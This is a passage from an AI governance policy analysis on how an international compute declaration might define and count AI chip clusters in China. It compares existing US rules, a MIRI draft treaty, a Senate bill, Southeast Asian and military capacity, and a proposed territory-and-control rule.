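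The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the other side a larger role. In a challenge inspection, one state asks inspectors to visit a place in another state, declared or not. The requesting state proposes a perimeter, and the inspected state may propose a different one. The inspectors and the inspected state then negotiate the final perimeter, so a company's fence or a government's earlier map does not determine where inspectors may look.

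A boundary drawn by the declaring state is still useful. The state knows which buildings share power, staff and equipment, and other governments can compare its map with satellite images. Those governments would ask questions if the boundary bent around one large building. But the map is not independent evidence that the declaration is complete, and it becomes much less useful if nobody has the right to ask about what is outside the boundary.

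One building can account for much of a data centre's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a new building roughly doubled the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in August 2026. If China had left that building outside the site's boundary, a declaration could have been accurate for everything inside the boundary and still missed about half of the capacity.

Inspectors would also find it harder to check what a data centre used to hold. Nuclear material can leave traces that environmental samples reveal after the material has gone, but an empty server hall gives little evidence of which chips it held. Related computing sites can also be far apart, so a rule that covered only buildings next to a declared campus would miss a chip cluster in another province, even if the same company used both sites over a dedicated line.

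## Which definition a compute declaration would need

Proposals for governing AI hardware usually set a size above which an owner has to report a group of chips, accept monitoring or apply for a licence. They measure that size in operations per second, electrical power or number of chips. None of the proposals described below bases these requirements on whether the chips belong to a national computing network.

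### Units in AI proposals

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created a domestic version of a compute declaration. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power (Federal Register, 2024). The order's initial definition covered machines in a single data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

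In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed, but never finalised, a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The draft kept the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second but raised the required network speed to more than 300 Gbit/s. It also dropped the words that limited a cluster to a single data centre, although it still referred to "data center networking". The department estimated that at most 15 companies would have to report.

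Both texts set the threshold in operations per second without specifying numerical precision. The threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits and about half as many at 8 bits. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's Horinger site can perform 0.8 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits, which would make it exempt, and twice that at 8 bits, which would make it reportable.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, has a far lower threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a "covered chip cluster" as one with more than 16 H100-equivalents of either computing capacity or memory. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, connected by links of more than 25 Gbit/s, or networked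 to work together. Each party would have to place all such clusters "within their jurisdiction" in declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections, updated at least every 90 days.

The MIRI draft avoids the precision problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits, because halving the length roughly doubles the speed. The draft's memory limit matters for chips such as Nvidia's H20, which has 96 gigabytes. Fourteen H20s would exceed that limit, but it would take 107 to exceed the limit on operations.

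*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including MIRI's, only four of which specify thresholds. Two of those four, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would start regulating clusters at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Bernie Sanders that has not become law, uses the building as its unit of reporting. It would require the energy department to publish a report on every AI data centre each quarter, with details of its finances, water, energy and jobs. The report would not have to include the number of chips.

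| Rule | What counts as one unit | Threshold | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Machines in one data centre, linked at over 100 Gbit/s | 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,500 to 101,000 |
| 2024 draft rule | Machines linked at over 300 Gbit/s | 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,500 to 101,000 |
| MIRI draft treaty | Chips in one place, or linked as described above | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 |
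| 2026 Senate bill | Connected sites under common ownership or operation | AI work "at scale", or over 20 megawatts with dense racks or liquid cooling | No fixed number, or 13,000 |

The last figure assumes 1.5 kilowatts per H100.

### Scoring the four tests

Five criteria help to compare these rules with the four tests of network membership. The first is completeness, the share of a country's AI capacity that the rule covers. Outsiders should also be able to check the declaration, and nobody should be able to take chips out of scope by relabelling them. The declaring state must be able to obtain the information, and the rule has to work in countries that have no national computing network.

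| Test | Completeness | Outside checks | Resistance to relabelling | State's knowledge | Use in other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location in a hub | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Connection to the monitoring platform | Fair | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Registration with planners | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| State ownership | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Capacity threshold on a state's territory | Good | Good for large sites | Fair | Fair | Good |

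If a declaration defined the network by location, outsiders could use satellite images to check where the large sites are. But Beijing can redraw the list of hubs, and officials have no compulsory inventory of the private chips inside them. The government already has data on every site the platform monitors, so a definition based on connection would be easier for it to report on. However, outsiders cannot see which sites are connected, and a company can take its site out of the definition by cutting the link.

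Registration has no "good" or "poor" ratings. Planners have records, some of them public, of most large new sites, but they learn little about the chips inside. An owner can avoid filing by using small existing buildings, but the chips are then less useful for large training runs. Most countries regulate large building projects, so the test could work elsewhere if the parties agreed on what a filing had to contain.

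State ownership would be the worst definition for a compute declaration. The three telecoms operators have at most about a tenth of China's intelligent compute, and a company can change who owns its chips in a day by selling them and renting them back. The government could get figures from its own companies fairly quickly, but only after they separated the chips they own from the chips they rent.

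The last criterion matters as much to Beijing as to anyone else. The United States has no national computing network, so if both countries had declared only their national networks in July 2026, China would have listed about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, by the platform's figure, and the United States none. Declaring only state-owned compute would produce a similar imbalance, because private companies own most American AI clusters.

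A capacity threshold rates only "fair" on relabelling because companies could divide large clusters into small ones. It also rates "fair" on the state's knowledge because China would need a new rule requiring private companies to report their chips.

### Chinese capacity in Southeast Asia

All four tests miss computing that Chinese companies use in other countries. Chinese internet companies have been building data centres in Southeast Asia for the past two years, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) cites a *New York Times* count of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Companies with part-Chinese ownership or Chinese customers built at least 29 of them.

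The newspaper counted sites, so its figure gives little idea of computing capacity. The figure also combines owners with customers. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1 million H100-equivalents in remote use is more helpful. That would be more than 60 per cent of the capacity inside China at the end of 2025.

New American export rules may slow the growth. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, reports that the licensing threshold is so low that almost any AI data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a US licence to serve companies headquartered in China. Yicai Global reported in December that Nvidia had also told local partners it was temporarily suspending shipments. But the chips already installed will stay where they are, and a compute agreement would still have to specify who declares them.

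Suppose the private company with 20,000 chips in China sets up a Malaysian subsidiary, which rents another 20,000 H100s from a local data-centre business. A Chinese version of the 2024 US draft would probably not cover the rented chips, even with a lower threshold. The draft covered American companies' "foreign branches", but a subsidiary is a separate company under Malaysian law, and a customer that rents computing does not clearly possess the chips. The Senate bill's definition includes companies under common control, so it would cover the subsidiary, but only if the subsidiary owned or operated the data centre.

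Under the MIRI draft, Malaysia would declare the chips because they are in its jurisdiction. If Malaysia has not joined, the agreement needs a second rule that makes China responsible for chips its companies own, operate or rent abroad.

### Military chips

There is little public evidence on military AI clusters in China. Tenders show small purchases, such as the eight H200s that an air force medical university sought in 2025, but not the total number of chips. Diplomacy has not produced a total either. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports an understanding from the two leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, but neither government has explained how it will work, and a promise about who makes decisions does not require either side to disclose how many chips its forces have.

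Of the four tests, ownership covers a military cluster most clearly, because the state owns the chips. A cluster could also be covered by its location if it is inside a hub. But a declaration that exempted military sites would give a government a reason to transfer chips to its armed forces, much as the Soviet Union tried to exempt tanks by moving them to naval units.

The MIRI draft's clause on chip clusters has no military exemption. At sensitive sites, the parties could agree on more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified programme probably bought its chips through channels that investigators can trace. This is less reassuring in China, where the armed forces could buy from Huawei, because foreign governments would need access to Huawei's sales records to trace those chips.

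Military work can also take place in civilian data centres. Alibaba co-founded an AI laboratory with links to the Chinese military, according to Faisal. A rule that exempted chips by *use* could therefore remove part of a commercial data centre from a declaration, and that part could change from day to day.

### Stored and smuggled chips

An AI chip in a box performs no operations, but its owner can install it in a few weeks if a hall and power supply are ready. The two American texts define a cluster by its network connections, so they would not cover a warehouse of unconnected chips. The MIRI draft would, because it defines chips in the same place as a cluster even if they are unconnected. It also treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed.

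There seems to be no good public estimate of how many AI chips are in storage in China. Estimates of the number of smuggled chips vary widely. Scher and colleagues put it at between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, a range that includes ChinaTalk's central estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

Restricted chips can also be inside a national hub. Two Chinese companies installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H100, in a Shanghai data centre, according to *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg article published by Free Malaysia Today. Those chips meet the location test under the regional reading, but a company with such chips might fear that reporting them would expose it to American penalties or cut off its supply. The parties could promise not to use declarations to enforce export controls. The United States might refuse because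 it would lose useful evidence, but without that promise the declaration would probably be least accurate for the most powerful foreign chips.

### One training run at several sites

A company can train one model at more than one site if the links between them are fast enough, as Fang Lei suggested, or if the training method needs little communication. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that lower-bandwidth training methods will make hardware thresholds harder to maintain.

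Suppose a company has 60,000 H100s at each of two campuses in different cities and uses all 120,000 to train one model. The 2023 order counted each data centre separately, and neither campus reaches its threshold at 16-bit precision. The 2024 draft might have counted the two campuses together, depending on whether a fast line between the cities qualifies as "data center networking".

The MIRI draft would count them together, but its bandwidth limit could also group unrelated sites in China, where the national network is supposed to connect data centres with fast links. On a literal reading, two sites with a link of more than 25 Gbit/s would be a single cluster, even if they had never run a job together. An office with ten chips could become part of a covered cluster because of its fibre connection. A better rule would combine sites when they work on the same training run, and record the bandwidth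 separately.

Other states would find joint training hard to detect. Satellites might show both campuses but not whether they were training the same model, so the parties would need access to network measurements or records of the work.

### Declaring the network first

The best argument for declaring only the national network is that China could do it soon. The government could report the capacity its monitoring platform already covers, without passing a law or asking private companies for new information.

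A modest start would also suit current relations between China and the United States. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. An analysis from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, argues that mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities will be difficult in the near term. If Chinese officials regard AI clusters as strategic, they are unlikely to start by listing every site.

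Some American analysts also favour small steps. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends holding regular exchanges between technical experts and considering restrictions only after the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow exchanged data on missile systems and worked together on inspection techniques. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, describe a possible path from limited declarations to yearly confidential disclosures that include data centres' locations and capacities.

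Capacity outside the network can grow without appearing in a declaration that covers only the network. Between the end of March and the end of July 2026, capacity outside the platform almost doubled, from 0.51 to 1.00 million PFLOPS, while the platform's capacity rose by only 6 per cent. A government that saw only the network figures would have concluded that Chinese computing was growing slowly.

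In this case other governments could have noticed the gap, because China published the national total. But China could stop publishing that figure if it became embarrassing. A network declaration would therefore be much more useful if it included the national total for the same date and with the same precision. The parties should also set a date for a broader rule to replace the network declaration, because a temporary exemption gives companies and ministries a reason to defend it.

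### A rule based on territory and control

A broader rule could cover all AI capacity above a threshold, whether or not it belonged to the national network. It might read:

> Each party declares every set of AI chips above 1,000 H100-equivalents on its territory. It also declares any such set abroad that it or a company headquartered there owns, operates or has rented for more than 90 days. Chips form one set if they are on one site or work on the same training run. They count whether or not they are installed, connected or switched on. For smaller sets, each party declares a national total.

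The wording covers military and stored chips without mentioning either. The rule on companies' headquarters covers the Malaysian subsidiary's rented chips, and the national total discourages a company from spreading thousands of chips among small rooms. The rental period is a guess. A shorter one would cover more training runs but also more routine cloud customers.

A lower threshold would cover more compute but require more entries. China had about 2.6 million H100-equivalents in September 2026. If every set were just over the threshold, a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents would produce about 260 entries for sites in China, and a threshold of 1,000 would produce about 2,600. A threshold of 16 could produce more than 160,000. The real numbers would be lower because many sites are much larger than the threshold.

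A site with 1,000 H100s is also large enough to need an energy review under Zhejiang's draft rules, so Chinese planners could use the review records to check whether the owner had reported the site.

Each entry would have fields for hub status, platform connection, project filing and ownership. The sample entry below is for the private company's site in China. It assumes that the 20,000 chips are Huawei Ascend 910Cs, at about 0.8 PFLOPS each. The other details are invented.

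| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number | CN-0417 |
| Date of figures | 31 December 2027 |
| Location | Coordinates, address and a map of the halls |
| Chips | 20,000 Ascend 910C |
| Status | 18,000 running, 1,400 switched off, 600 in storage |
| Serial numbers | Full list, for inspectors only |
| Capacity | 16,000 PFLOPS (FP16), or about 16,200 H100-equivalents |
| Maximum power supply | 40 megawatts |
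| Building owner | Private company A |
| Chip owner | Private company A |
| Operator | Private company A |
| Main user | Private company A |
| State ownership of chips | None |
| In a national hub | No |
| State platform | Provincial platform, monitoring only |
| Project filing | Yes, with the project code |
| Joint training with other sites | CN-0522, over a 400 Gbit/s line |

If the company cut its link to the provincial platform, one field would change and the 20,000 chips would stay in the declaration. The same would happen if it sold the chips to a state-owned leasing firm or if Beijing added the company's city to a hub.

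The fields would also let other governments check the declaration against China's own statistics. They could add up the capacity of every entry marked "in a national hub" and compare the result with the hub share that officials publish, and do the same for the monitoring platform. A large mismatch would give them a specific question to ask, but it would not prove that China had hidden anything, because the two counts might use different dates or thresholds.

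Some chips would appear twice. Malaysia would list the subsidiary's rented chips because they are on its territory, and China would list them because a Chinese company rents them. Both entries should carry the Malaysian entry number, so that anyone calculating a world total could count the chips only once.

### Secrecy, cost and sovereignty

Companies and armed forces would not want a public list of their chips and locations, so the declaration could have two levels. The public part might give national totals and the number of sites, while inspectors and officials from the other parties would see the individual entries. The Commerce Department planned to treat returns under its 2024 draft as confidential. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, included a classified agreement on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams.

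Technical methods can protect some information about what happens inside a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash, a short code calculated from data, for all traffic entering and leaving a site. The operator could later show that its declared work matches the codes. The method is meant for sites that inspectors already know about, and the paper expressly excludes undeclared computing.

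The reporting burden is a weaker objection, at least for large sites. The Commerce Department estimated that its draft would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had to report, each would spend about 330 hours, including time spent on questions about their AI models and clusters. That is little work for a business that owns tens of thousands of AI chips. The objection would be stronger with a threshold of 16, because universities and small companies would have to report too.

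Chinese officials might also object that the rule interferes with how China runs its economy. A declaration would not change who owns the chips or, by itself, limit how many China could build. Inspections are more intrusive, but other governments could check many large sites without them. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a system for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 chips looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's, so the parties would need records or visits to check a site that small.

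Disputes over "control" are harder to avoid. For example, a Chinese company might own 40 per cent of a Malaysian operator and have a contract for most of its chips. The rule could require a party to list every site that meets *any* of the conditions on owning, operating or renting, and to explain any disagreement in the entry. Declaring too much is fairly harmless if duplicates can be removed using the entry numbers, but a site that each state leaves to the other appears on neither list.

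### Transparency, a cap or a halt

The threshold and the level of detail depend on what the parties want to achieve.

| Purpose | Possible threshold (H100-equivalents) | Main additional requirement | National network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 10,000 | National total for the same date | Useful first step |
| Cap on capacity | 1,000 | Agreed way to count smaller and foreign sites | Too easy to evade |
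| Halt to large training runs | 16 to 100 | Monitoring of what the chips do | Not enough |

If the purpose is transparency, a partial declaration can be valuable as long as everyone knows what it leaves out. A threshold of 10,000 would cover the sites that outsiders have the best chance of checking. The parties could learn from mistakes in the first few declarations without accusing one another of breaking a limit.

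Under a cap, every omitted chip is capacity above the limit, and a company could avoid the cap by leaving the network. How to treat foreign sites also becomes more contentious, because the rented chips in Malaysia would have to count against either China's limit or Malaysia's. Assigning them to the host would encourage companies to move to countries that are below their limits. Assigning them to the user's home country seems better at preventing this, but requires reliable information about customers.

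A halt to training needs the lowest threshold, because a small cluster can complete a large training run if given enough time. The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At 8-bit precision and half their maximum speed, 10,000 H100s would reach that limit in 1.2 days, 1,000 in 12 days, and 16 in two years. A declaration that exempted clusters of 1,000 chips would therefore leave out many that could break the ban in less than a month.

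The parties would also have to know what the declared chips were being used for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a violator might do forbidden research on a small secret cluster, then use a large monitored one for the main training run. An accurate list of the large cluster's chips would not reveal this, but a review of the training methods might.

Finding the smaller clusters remains the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much less reliable below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that a determined state might hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000. A cluster of 10,000 could exceed MIRI's training limit in little more than a day. Scher and colleagues would therefore combine declarations with chip sales records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They expect authorities to take up to two years to find all the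 clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents.
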